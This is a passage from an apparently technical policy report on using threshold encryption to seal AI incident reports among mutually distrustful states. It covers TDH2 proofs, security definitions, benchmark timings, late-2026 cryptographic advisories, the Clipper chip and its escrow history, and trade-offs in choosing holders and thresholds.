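The remedy is a short proof attached to each partial decryption. When the group creates the key, it publishes 2 raised to each holder's share. B2's value is 2³ = 8. B2 then has to prove that the exponent that turns 2 into 8 also turns 16 into its partial decryption, without revealing that the exponent is 3:

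1. B2 picks a random number, say 5, and publishes 2⁵ = 9 and 16⁵ = 6.
2. A hash of everything published so far produces a challenge that B2 cannot choose. Say it is 4.
3. B2 replies with 5 + 4×3 = 17, or 6 modulo 11.
4. Anyone can check that 2⁶ equals 9 × 8⁴ (both are 18) and that 16⁶ equals 6 × 2⁴ (both are 4).

The random 5 hides the share inside the reply. If B2 had sent the false value 4, the last check would have compared 4 with 6 × 4⁴ = 18 and failed. The other holders could then discard B2's answer, ask A1 or A2 instead, and show everyone that B2 had cheated. The proof doesn't help if B2 sends nothing.

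### Disguised reports and labels

Plain ElGamal has a serious flaw here, because it would let a rival read someone else's sealed report. Suppose the rival copies the sealed report (16, 1), multiplies the first number by 2, and multiplies the second by 13 and by 2. The result, (9, 3), looks unrelated to the original pair but decrypts to 18, twice the original message. The rival deposits (9, 3) as a minor incident of its own and asks the holders to open it. They see no reason to object, since the request comes from the depositor. The rival then halves 18 to recover the original message.

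Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. To stop it, the depositor must attach a proof that it knows the random exponent used to make the ciphertext, and the holders must check the proof before computing anything. The rival can't produce a proof for (9, 3), because it knows the 1 it added to the exponent but not the original 4. Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro published TDH2, a threshold version of ElGamal with such a proof, in 1998, and Barbaraci and colleagues include it in their software.

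The proof can also cover a label, the public text that Camenisch and Shoup's scheme binds to a ciphertext. For an incident report, the label could contain the outer notice and the opening rules, such as "three of five holders, after a confirmed attack on critical infrastructure". Covering the label only requires including it in the hash that produces the challenge. If anyone edits the rules or moves them to a different report, the proof fails and an honest holder's software will not respond.

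A label prevents arguments about what the rules were, but holders can still ignore it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their design, where the legal conditions for decryption depend on the regulators' procedures and a log of every decryption.

### What the security proofs cover

Each of these schemes comes with a proof that a certain kind of attacker can't break it without solving a hard mathematical problem. The kind of attacker has varied from paper to paper. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) say their paper, *Threshold Public-Key Encryption*, is the first dedicated study of the basic definitions.

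Many papers prove security against an attacker who controls k−1 holders and assume that an attacker who controls fewer must be weaker. Brzuska and colleagues found that this doesn't follow if the attacker can also see honest holders' partial decryptions of the report it is after. To show this, they built a deliberately strange scheme in which a hidden group of k−1 holders, such as a secret pair in a three-of-five system, can open everything. The scheme can still be proved secure if the attacker can't ask for partial decryptions.

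No one would design a real system like this, but a holder that received two partial decryptions before an opening failed would be in much the same position, which the weaker proofs don't cover. The states choosing a scheme should therefore ask which definition of security its proof meets. Threshold ElGamal does well on this point, since Brzuska and colleagues proved the 1989 scheme secure against attackers who only watch. They also give two general methods for upgrading such schemes to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks.

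The 1998 proof for TDH2 covers an attacker who decides in advance which holders to corrupt. A real intelligence service would look at all five and then go after the ones with the worst security. In *Back to the future*, Shoup (2025) made a small change to TDH2 and proved that the new version, TDH2a, resists attackers who choose their targets as they go. The improvement is modest for five holders. There are only 16 ways to pick two or fewer of them, so the old proof can be extended to the stronger attacker by weakening its guarantee by a factor of at most 16. For a committee of a hundred, the number of combinations is enormous, so the new proof matters much more.

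A variant called TDH2abc may be more useful in practice. Operators can swap it into a running TDH2 system without changing the public key, so the holders could upgrade their software and still open reports sealed years earlier.

### How fast it is

Li and colleagues tested the same setup as the example above, with five holders and a threshold of three. All 30 trials succeeded, and a joint decryption took 190 milliseconds on average. Distributing the keys, which is done only once, took 547 milliseconds. However, the "regulators" were Python programs simulated on a single computer with a laptop processor, without a real network or the tamper-resistant hardware that would store real shares. Nearly all of the 190 milliseconds was spent passing messages between the programs. The paper gives 0.01 milliseconds for the cryptographic step, which is suspiciously quick for this kind of arithmetic in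 Python. The simulator may have timed the recombining of Shamir shares, which takes much less computation than the decryption the paper describes.

Barbaraci and colleagues provide better evidence, because they used separate machines. They ran Thetacrypt on networks of 7, 31 and 127 nodes, with thresholds of 3, 11 and 43. Each node had one 2.2 gigahertz virtual processor. In some runs all the nodes were in one data centre, and in others they were spread across Frankfurt, Sydney, Toronto and San Francisco, with average round trips of up to about 100 milliseconds. A trusted dealer handed out the keys, so the results don't cover distributed key generation.

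With TDH2, the seven-node network handled about 64 decryptions a second before delays began to climb. The figure was 8 for 31 nodes and 2 for 127. Spreading the nodes around the world made each decryption slower but left these capacities unchanged. Lengthening the messages from 256 bytes to 4 kilobytes had no significant effect.

If one processor can handle 64 decryptions a second, it spends at most about 16 milliseconds on each. A group of seven can decrypt a report in well under a second, even with a message or two between continents.

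Getting the holders to agree will take far longer than decryption, so faster cryptography would make no practical difference to an emergency opening. Someone has to reach the right officials, confirm that the request is genuine, check it against the rules and perhaps wake a minister. A call on the US-Chinese military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, which is about 900,000 times as long as the decryption took in Li and colleagues' test.

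The speed is a drawback if a quorum decides to break the rules. At 64 a second, it could open a year of the daily deposits imagined in the previous section in less than 90 seconds. Something other than the decryption itself has to slow the group down. In Li and colleagues' design, for example, each share sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that requires two forms of authentication. If it required them for every report, opening many reports would at least be tedious.

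### How long a report stays secret

The holders keep copies of the ciphertext and can't be forced to delete them. If someone finds an efficient way to compute discrete logarithms, the threshold will no longer protect the report, because an attacker could compute the private key from the public key without any shares and without the holders noticing. In the example, that means working out that 13 is 2⁷.

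A sufficiently large quantum computer could do this, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. No machine of that size is known to exist, but an opponent can store ciphertexts now and wait for one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already doing so (press release quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). They usually have to intercept the traffic first, but the depositor of a sealed report sends a copy to every holder, including rivals. Neither renewing the shares nor switching to a better algorithm for new deposits protects these old copies.

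How much this matters depends on the contents. A description of a software flaw becomes much less useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, which may take months or a few years. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen more transmissible could still be dangerous in 2060. A cautious depositor might keep such material on its own systems and deposit only a fingerprint, but the holders could then never read the material without the depositor's help.

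### The discoveries of late 2026

New doubts arose about the mathematics in the week before this was written. In the same press release, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The new reason it gave was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public but are bringing forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

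The NSA asked operators to look out for certain algorithms, including EdDSA, pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves except the larger P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from this that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentions no leap in quantum hardware.

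Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so he would expect the advisory to include them with or without a new attack. In a post collected by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed by then, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Google then announced that from March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use keys on the 256-bit curve P-256, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). That fits Valsorda's reading, though it would also be a sensible precaution if he were wrong. As of 5 December there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in real use.

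Barbaraci and colleagues ran TDH2 on Ed25519, a 256-bit curve, and their other joint decryption scheme on a pairing-friendly curve of similar size. The NSA told operators to look for both types of curve. If Valsorda is right, anyone with the attack and enough computing power could open reports sealed under either setup without any holder's help. TDH2 isn't tied to one curve, so its users could move to P-384, but Valsorda regards that as a stopgap, and it wouldn't protect reports already deposited. Until the affected algorithms are public, it would be unwise to rely on a 256-bit curve alone for anything that must stay secret for a long time.

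On 30 November Anthropic separately published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematical basis of the likely replacements, including ML-KEM, the main post-quantum encryption standard. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports a review group's estimate that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels, so it has no practical effect on them. The group expects improvements and recommends using the highest available security level and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they reported to the government don't affect ML-KEM either.

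### Threshold decryption after ElGamal

ML-KEM is therefore the natural replacement, but its decryption is hard to split among holders. ElGamal decryption raises a number to a power, which can be done in parts. ML-KEM decryption involves rounding, then a hash and a trial re-encryption to check that nobody has tampered with the ciphertext. Holders can each add Shamir shares or multiply them by known numbers and still combine the results correctly, but this does not work for rounding or hashing. They could instead compute the whole procedure jointly on their shares, which takes far more work, or use a lattice scheme designed for joint decryption.

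Standards are still some way off. The US standards agency NIST has issued a Threshold Call for schemes in which several parties share a key. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) explains that the call requires the output of a threshold scheme to work with the corresponding conventional algorithm. Ideally, this would let a company encrypt a sealed report with ordinary ML-KEM software and leave joint decryption to the holders. Porechna's survey, which concerns signatures and covers material up to August 2026, notes that NIST has standardised its two main post-quantum signature methods only for a single signer. On encryption, Brzuska and colleagues still described standardisation as ongoing in the July 2026 revision of their paper.

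Sealed reports may not need to wait, because a depositor can safely act as the dealer for its own report. A dealer is dangerous when it knows a key that protects other people's secrets, but a depositor already knows what is in its report. The depositor would encrypt the report with a fresh AES key, split the key into five Shamir shares, and encrypt each share with one holder's ML-KEM public key. To open the report, three holders would decrypt their shares and combine them to rebuild the AES key, which opens only that report. At ML-KEM's highest security level, the five encrypted shares would add about 8 kilobytes to the deposit.

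This design is an inference from standard parts, and it has drawbacks. When the holders change, they must renew the shares for every stored report instead of the shares of one master key. A dishonest depositor could also send out inconsistent shares, so that some groups of three recover the key and others get nonsense. Takahashi and Zaverucha's proof for Kyber, the algorithm that became ML-KEM, shows that one recipient can recover one key. Somebody would have to extend it to show that all five shares come from the same polynomial.

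Post-quantum algorithms are also relatively new, which is why the NSA's urgency surprised Schneier. A depositor can hedge by encrypting the report so that a reader needs two keys, one sealed with threshold ElGamal and the other distributed through ML-KEM. Browsers already combine old and new algorithms this way, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the traffic. The holders would have to run two procedures at each opening, which adds well under a second of computing but doubles the software that five suspicious governments have to inspect.

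A developer could also avoid public-key encryption entirely by generating a thousand random AES keys in advance, splitting each into shares, and sending every holder its shares on a memory stick by courier. Each holder would receive about 32 kilobytes. When an incident occurred, the developer would encrypt the report with the next unused key and tell the holders its number. The holders could open a few unused keys at random to check that the developer had split them honestly. Neither a quantum computer nor a weakness in elliptic curves would help an attacker, who would have to break AES or steal three sets of shares. But every depositor would have to deliver its shares beforehand, so a company that had never expected to report anything could not use the system when an incident occurred.

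## The Clipper chip and the record of key escrow

Clipper, a US government programme, is the best-known attempt at key escrow. In 1994, officers from two federal agencies carried its key shares on floppy disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages. The government had given up on the programme by the end of the decade. Some of Clipper's problems came from trying to cover everyone's communications, but others would affect any escrow.

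### How Clipper worked

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip for encrypting telephone calls, faxes and data. The administration made it a voluntary federal standard in February 1994. The chip was meant to give the public strong encryption that police could decrypt with a wiretap order. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes the system as it stood in June 1994. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning was one of five outside experts who reviewed the classified parts.

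The NSA designed the cipher, Skipjack, which used 80-bit keys, compared with 56-bit keys for DES, the standard cipher of the time. Two telephones agreed on a new session key for each call. Each chip also had its own permanent key, the unit key, which it used only to encrypt a copy of the session key for the police.

At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field. The field contained the encrypted session key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short number that lets a receiver detect changes to the data. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. Police with the family key could see which chip was in use, but they needed its unit key to decrypt the call.

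Two agencies, NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division, each held one component of every unit key. One component was a random number as long as the key. The other was the exclusive-or of the key and that number, with a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the key were 1011 and the random number 0110, the other component would be 1101. Either component alone is consistent with every possible key, but the exclusive-or of the two recovers the key.

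An officer from each agency had to be present while the chips were programmed, and if one left the room, everyone else had to leave too. Each agency kept four copies of its components, split between a main site and a backup site.

An authorised wiretap worked like this:

1. The police took a court order to the telephone company, which routed the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. If a call seemed to be encrypted, an officer fed it into a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board. This used the family key to read the chip's serial number.
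3. The police sent both agencies a certificate giving the serial number, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the particular PC they would use. A government lawyer confirmed that the wiretap was authorised.
4. At each agency, two officers opened a double-locked safe, copied the component for that chip onto a disk and carried it to the monitoring site.
5. The officers checked that they had the right PC, loaded their disks and typed in the wiretap's expiry date. The PC combined the components into the unit key.
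6. The PC used the unit key to decrypt each call's session key, and the session key to decrypt the call. One party's unit key was enough for both sides of the conversation.
7. When the wiretap ended, the police told the PC to erase the unit key, and both agencies received confirmation.

The designers hoped to automate most of this, so that police could start decrypting within two hours of sending the certificate. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any components for a real wiretap.

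Clipper was a two-of-two scheme, but both holders belonged to the executive branch of one government. They weren't supposed to exercise much judgement either, because the Attorney General's procedures specified that the agencies "shall release" their components when they received a proper certificate. The split protected users from a thief or a corrupt official in one agency, but not from a government willing to break its own rules.

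The handover also gave the police more access than they needed. Once the PC had the unit key, it could decrypt every call made with that chip, including calls recorded before the agencies released their components. After that, only procedures and the PC's software limited what the police could read. Threshold decryption avoids this because each opening reveals only one report.

### Blaze's attack

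A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid access field. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how the chip checked whether a field was valid. He could study this on Tessera, a plug-in email encryption card that used a related chip. The NSA had given him samples of the card and agreed to let him publish his results.

In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls his experiments with a key escrow card. The card rejected a law enforcement access field if he changed a single bit or reused the field from an earlier session. But a receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's 16-bit checksum and couldn't verify that the encrypted session key was real.

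The 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random string passes about once in 65,536 tries. A user could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string with a message, and the recipient's chip would accept it too. Both users would get the full strength of Skipjack, but anyone with a warrant would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. Blaze estimated in his draft that finding such a string would take 28 minutes. Denning and Smid later gave an average of 42 minutes, or about 26 tries a second.

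NIST did not dispute the finding. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released in June 1994, it pointed out that the attack did not expose anyone's messages and was far too slow for telephone calls. It added that government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature, and that there were easier ways to do so, such as encrypting the message by another method first. That last point was correct, but it was a weak defence of a system meant for catching criminals, who would have reason to evade it.

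A longer checksum would have stopped this attack, since the same card would need about 22 billion years to defeat a 64-bit one. The government instead proposed that cards count faulty fields and pause or lock up after too many. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, objected that an attacker could then disable someone else's device by flooding it with faulty fields, which would be a serious problem for an ambulance service.

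They also found attacks that would work with a checksum of any length. In one, they used two real Clipper chips and made chip B encrypt messages under the same session key as chip A but send A's access field. The messages appeared to come from A, so police would ask for the unit key of an innocent person. In another, two criminals agree on a session key and derive a second key from it. They encrypt their call with the first key but send access fields made for the second. The fields are genuine and their checksums are correct, but the police recover the second key, which doesn't decrypt the call.

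In each case the chip checked that the field was well formed, but not that it could be used to decrypt the conversation it came with. An escrow for incident reports would have the same weakness if the holders accepted any ciphertext in the right format.

Later designs solved part of this problem. Hoyle and Mitchell's *On solutions to the key escrow problem* describes "binding cryptography", in which the sender attaches extra data that lets any observer check that the recipient and the escrow agent have been sent the same key. Damgård's *Scalable Key-Escrow* (2003) proposes a system in which the user proves to everyone that the ciphertext can be opened, as the verifiable encryption described earlier does for sealed reports. The servers in Damgård's system share one secret, whereas the Clipper agencies had to store two components for every chip.

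Holders of incident reports also have more time for checking than a Clipper telephone did. They can check a proof when the deposit arrives and publicly refuse the deposit if the proof fails. Clipper left checking to the chip in the other caller's phone, so the government would learn of a bad access field only when it tried to use it.

### Why the policy failed

Blaze's paper made the front page of the *New York Times*, and some scholars have held it at least partly responsible for Clipper's demise. The timing doesn't fit that account very well, because the administration was still promoting escrow in 1996. In July of that year it announced a version called "key recovery", in which trusted private companies would keep the keys. In October it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. Eleven companies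 formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members.

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, tried to determine why the policy ended. They asked 55 people for interviews and spoke to 11, including former officials, lobbyists, cryptographers and privacy campaigners. They conclude that the main cause was the technology industry's argument that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government could decrypt them.

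Several officials who had worked on the policy agreed. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's encryption committee, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that the policy wouldn't work if companies didn't want it to. Opposition abroad strengthened the industry's case. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed the American proposals at the OECD, whose 1997 policy paper did not support escrow. The European Commission rejected escrow that October.

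The other explanations have less support, though none is empty:

- Free encryption software such as PGP showed that the government could not keep strong encryption to itself. But few people could use PGP, and McConnell remembered it as "background noise" in policy discussions.
- Privacy campaigners won court rulings that treated computer code as protected speech. Richard George of the NSA thought these rulings and the wider public anger were decisive. McConnell said that the briefings sent to senior officials and the President never mentioned the cases.
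- Congress was deadlocked. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in 2003 that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have killed it. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave this little weight, and none of the main encryption bills passed.

Eleven interviews about events more than twenty years earlier are limited evidence, and two of the interviewees had lobbied for industry and might exaggerate its influence. But McConnell, Reinsch and Denning had no obvious reason to do so, since the companies had defeated them, and the conclusion is probably right. The technical criticism is still relevant, because the system's flaws and secret cipher gave foreign customers good reason to distrust it.

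Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound access field, because the key database would have been a tempting target and the chip made encryption expensive just as software was making it nearly free. AT&T, the only company to bring a full product to market, sold its Clipper telephone for more than $1,000.

A sealed-report system would not need a mass market, because if the EU's estimate of 5 to 15 providers is about right, a few agreements would cover most of the developers that matter. However, those developers and their governments would want to know who else could get the keys, much as Clipper's foreign customers did. Making the system voluntary would not remove this concern, since Clipper was voluntary too. Jarvis and Martin cite a classified FBI report from 1992 that favoured banning encryption that police could not read. A company might similarly suspect that a voluntary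 deposit would become compulsory once the system existed.

Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel until 1994, thought nobody had examined the industry's argument closely. He suggested that a product sold in Turkey could have had its keys escrowed there, subject to Turkish courts. Cryptographers worked out how escrow might operate across borders, but sealed reports raise a different problem.

### Escrow between countries that distrust each other

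Suppose Alice in one country writes to Bob in another. Police in either country may want to read the message, but a warrant from one has no force in the other. They may also not want the other country to know whom they are investigating. The schemes of the 1990s therefore tried to let each government read the message without involving the other.

In the Royal Holloway scheme, which Nigel Jefferies, Chris Mitchell and Michael Walker published in 1995, each country has a trusted third party that manages its users' keys. If Alice and Bob are in different countries, their third parties share a secret. Each third party can combine the secret with Bob's name to compute Bob's receiving key, the private key he uses for messages from Alice's country. Alice has a sending key, and her third party keeps a copy. Her sending key and Bob's receiving key together produce the key that protects the message.

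Hoyle and Mitchell consider four kinds of warrant. Alice's government can read everything she sends by obtaining her sending key. It can also read everything Bob receives from people in its own country, because its third party can compute his receiving key for that country. Bob's government can read what he receives from abroad, using a separate key for each foreign third party. If Bob's government wants Alice's messages, its third party can supply keys for only one correspondent at a time. Neither government needs to ask or tell the other in any of these cases.

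The Royal Holloway scheme requires people to trust each third party not to misuse its keys. In *Key Escrow in Mutually Mistrusting Domains*, Chen, Gollmann and Mitchell replace each third party with a group whose members nobody has to trust individually. In one of their two designs, a joint group serves both countries, and any k members can recover the key to a conversation. In the other, each country has its own group, and any k members of either group can recover the key without the other country's help.

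In *Key Escrow in Multiple Domains*, Chen and Mitchell extend the idea to many countries. They imagine two mobile phone users who are citizens of different countries, work in two others, subscribe to networks in two more and are travelling in another two, so eight governments might want to listen. Each country has one agency, which puts a public number in a shared file. Every agency can combine its own secret with the public numbers to compute the same key. As long as the file doesn't record who reads it, no agency can tell which of the others are interested in a user.

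| Design | Who keeps the means to decrypt | Who can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Two agencies of one government | The police, once both agencies hand over their components |
| Royal Holloway | One third party in each country | Either country alone, with some limits on foreign senders |
| Joint group | One group serving both countries | Any k members of the group |
| Separate groups | One group in each country | Any k members of either group |
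| Many countries | One agency in each country | Any one agency |
| Sealed report | n holders from several states or institutions | Any k holders together |

Most of these designs have the opposite access rule from the one incident reports need. A depositor doesn't want a rival government to read its report alone, and certainly not in secret. Of the international designs, only the joint group resembles what a sealed report needs. Even in that design, k members first rebuild each user's private number, which could also unlock that user's other conversations that relied on the same number. Chen and colleagues leave open whether countries that distrust each other could agree on the members, calling it a political question.

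Chen and colleagues insist that no country should control how a key is made, and distributed key generation gives sealed reports the same protection. They also show how one group can pass a secret to another without anyone rebuilding it, while each new member checks the shares it receives. Holders would need to do this when one committee replaces another.

In the many-country design, one agency acts as chair and computes some of the public numbers for the others. If nobody checks these numbers, a dishonest chair can publish a false one that leaves the others with the wrong key, so that only the chair can decrypt. A secretariat that set up the holders' keys could try something similar, so each holder should check the public key for itself before any developer uses it.

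### Fair cryptosystems and shadow keys

In 1992 Silvio Micali proposed "fair cryptosystems", in which users make their own keys instead of having the government make them. A user splits the private key among several trustees and gives each one a way to check that its piece is genuine, so the trustees can be sure that together they hold the right key. An authority approves the matching public key only after the user has done this.

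Joe Kilian and Tom Leighton found a way to evade key escrow when users split their own private keys among trustees. As Chen and colleagues explain the attack, a criminal makes two key pairs at once, chosen so that anyone can compute the second public key from the first by a simple rule. The criminal gives the trustees an honest split of the first private key and keeps the second private key secret. An accomplice who does the same can exchange messages with the criminal using their second key pairs. The trustees' pieces pass every check but belong to keys the criminals don't use, and the authorities may never notice. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by having the trustees contribute to the key, so that users can't plan a second one in advance.

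The attack works only if the suspect creates the key. With a sealed report, the holders normally create the key and the depositor only encrypts with it, so a shadow key would not help the depositor. The risk comes from the holders instead, which is another reason for them to generate the key jointly.

Frankel and Yung objected to fair cryptosystems for a different reason. A sender encrypts a message with the recipient's public key, so police who want to read a suspect's outgoing mail must open the keys of everyone the suspect writes to. A criminal could exploit this by writing to as many senior officials as possible, so that police would have to open the officials' keys too. Sealed reports are all encrypted to one joint key, so opening one doesn't expose another person's key. The designers should still check what else each opening would unlock.

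### Limiting what a warrant opens

A wiretap warrant covers a limited period, but a Clipper chip's unit key worked for the life of the chip. In 1995 Arjen Lenstra, Peter Winkler and Yacov Yacobi proposed an escrow system in which the key released under a warrant would decrypt only messages from the warrant's period. The warrant could name one person or a pair of people communicating with each other.

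Hoyle and Mitchell describe a simple way to get a similar time limit. An escrow agent holds a long-term key for each user and puts it through a one-way function together with the date to produce a different key each day. For a 30-day warrant, the agent gives the police 30 daily keys. The police can't work backwards from these to the long-term key, so they can't compute the key for day 31.

Holders of incident reports could limit the damage from a failure of the threshold system by using a new joint key every month. If someone stole or rebuilt the key for March, the reports from February and April would stay sealed.

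Partial key escrow, another old idea, might slow down a group that wanted to open everything. The agents receive all but, say, 40 bits of each key, and anyone who wants to decrypt must find the rest by trial and error. Hoyle and Mitchell were sceptical because too few missing bits make no difference and too many obstruct lawful access.

Their doubts also apply here. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would need about nine minutes on average to find 40 missing bits. That delay would be tolerable in one emergency, but opening a year of daily deposits from 15 developers would take the machine about five weeks. This would stop a small institution from browsing the deposits, but a major state with a thousand such machines could open the whole year's deposits in under an hour.

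### The Abelson objections

The most influential technical case against escrow comes from two reports by overlapping groups of cryptographers and computer scientists, both with Hal Abelson as first author. Eleven of them wrote *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* in 1997. They warned that building the infrastructure governments wanted was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field" (quoted in Jarvis and Martin). Jim Dempsey, then a privacy advocate, told Jarvis and Martin that the report stopped the government from simply asking people to trust it. The same eleven and four others returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015.

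Much of the 1997 argument concerned governments' demands for access without the user's knowledge, worldwide adoption, round-the-clock service, and coverage of live communications as well as stored files. A sealed-report system needs round-the-clock service for emergencies, but it can drop the other demands. The holders can tell the depositor about every opening, only a few organisations have to take part, and the system doesn't involve anyone's calls or messages. This makes the problem much easier, but it doesn't answer all the objections.

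Secure systems are hard to build, and every new feature adds ways for them to fail. Government access is an especially difficult feature to add because it has to work across many products and agencies, and its secrecy makes testing harder. The authors conclude that adding it would weaken security for everyone who uses those products. They cite a case in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders used a wiretapping function built into Vodafone's network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people.

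This objection is much weaker for sealed reports, because a developer can deposit one without changing its products or its customers' encryption. A flaw in the escrow software would expose reports, not everyone's telephone calls. But the software would still be complicated, since it would need distributed key generation, proofs about ciphertexts, joint decryption and probably two kinds of encryption. Even the NSA, which had far more experience than most institutions that might hold a share, designed Clipper with a checksum that one researcher could defeat using a plug-in card.

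Key escrow removes forward secrecy, which protects old messages if keys are stolen later. Modern messaging systems provide it by using temporary keys and deleting them soon afterwards, so a thief who breaks into a phone today can't decrypt messages that someone recorded last year. Escrow requires somebody to keep a means of decrypting old messages, so a later theft can expose them.

Depositing a report doesn't weaken the forward secrecy of the depositor's ordinary communications. The report itself can't have forward secrecy, because others need to be able to read it later, so a stolen joint key would expose every old report encrypted with it.

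Monthly keys would reduce the damage and let the holders make old reports unreadable. In a three-of-five system, if three holders destroy their shares of an old key and any backups, the other two can't use it, so none of the holders can read that month's reports even if some have kept the ciphertext. The group would first have to decide how long reports might be needed, because it couldn't reverse the destruction.

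An escrow agent is worth attacking because it keeps keys that open many people's data, and even well-defended institutions get hacked. In 2024, US officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telephone companies and copied information connected with court-ordered wiretaps. The system built for lawful access had created a valuable target for a foreign government.

Splitting the key makes it harder for an outsider to steal. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of stealing any particular holder's share, and the chances are independent. The attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of getting three of five shares in a year, compared with a 5% chance of getting the whole key if one body kept it.

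But some of the most likely attackers would already hold shares. In the earlier example, bloc B controls two of the five shares and needs only one more. Its chance of stealing at least one of the other three is about 14%, which is worse for the depositor than giving the whole key to a single neutral body. Raising the threshold to four would cut this to 0.7% but would also give each bloc a veto. The percentages are invented, but the comparison shows why a threshold can't be judged without knowing which holders might work together.

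A collection of sealed incident reports would be a more valuable target for a foreign intelligence service than the telephone calls that Clipper would have covered. Most of those calls were of no interest to such a service, whereas the reports would contain almost nothing except details that somebody considered dangerous. Of the technical objections to Clipper, this one applies most strongly to sealed incident data, and it strengthens the case for depositing only a fingerprint of the most dangerous material.

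Software and its users cross borders, so if one government can demand access to encrypted data, others will ask for it too. There is no agreed rule for which demands a company must obey. Either every government gets access, including repressive ones, or companies have to build different products for different countries.

In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to the encrypted cloud backups of users anywhere in the world. Apple responded that February by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from the UK. In August, after months of dispute between the American and British governments, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, however, newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

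A sealed report avoids part of this problem, because its depositor can agree to the opening rules in advance and attach them to the ciphertext. If the holders are spread across enough countries, no single court can order a quorum to decrypt. But a court could still order a holder in its own country to take part, or forbid it to, whatever the international agreement said. It could also order the developer to hand over the original report. The agreement that appoints the holders has to set out which court orders they should obey, because cryptography can't settle that. A holder whose own courts could overrule the agreement may be a poor choice.

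## Who holds the key shares

With n holders and a threshold of k, the group can still open a report when n−k holders are missing, and the report stays secret even if k−1 holders collude to read it. These two margins add up to n−1, so in a group of fixed size, raising one lowers the other. With five holders, a threshold of three tolerates two absent holders and two colluding ones, while a threshold of four tolerates one absent holder and three colluding ones.

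Suppose each of the five holders, independently of the others, has a 10% chance of being unreachable when someone asks to open the sealed data and a 5% chance of being controlled by an attacker.

| Threshold | Chance that an opening is possible | Chance that an attacker controls a quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.26% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.14% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.85% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.05% | 0.00003% |

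A three-of-five threshold looks like the best compromise. Compared with two of five, it lowers availability by less than one percentage point and makes a hostile quorum about 20 times less likely. At four of five, roughly one emergency opening in twelve would fail. A larger group can improve on three of five on both counts. Four of seven gives 99.73% availability and a 0.02% chance of a hostile quorum.

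The percentages are invented, but the bigger problem is the assumption that holders are independent, because states often aren't.

### Blocs and casting votes

Suppose again that a developer in bloc A has lost control of a model and bloc B wants to read the report. A1 and A2 will probably get the same instructions. If both refuse, a three-of-five opening needs B1, B2 and N all to be reachable, which lowers its chance of success from 99% to 73%. Secrecy is also weaker because, as the previous section showed, bloc B starts with two shares and has about a 14% chance of stealing a third.

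No threshold solves this for five holders. As in the earlier example, a threshold of three gives N the casting vote, and a threshold of four gives each bloc a veto. A threshold of two lets either bloc open every report by itself, and a threshold of five gives every holder a veto.

Adding neutral holders helps more than changing the threshold. With three neutral bodies instead of one, there would be seven holders, and the threshold could be four. If bloc A refused, bloc B would need any two of the three neutral bodies, so none of them would have a casting vote. An opening would then be possible 92% of the time instead of 73%. Bloc B's chance of stealing enough shares would fall from 14% to 2.3%, because it would have to steal two shares instead of one. However, the two blocs would hold four shares between them, so they could open a report from a third country without consulting any neutral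 body. A threshold of five would prevent that, but bloc B would then need all three neutral bodies whenever bloc A refused.

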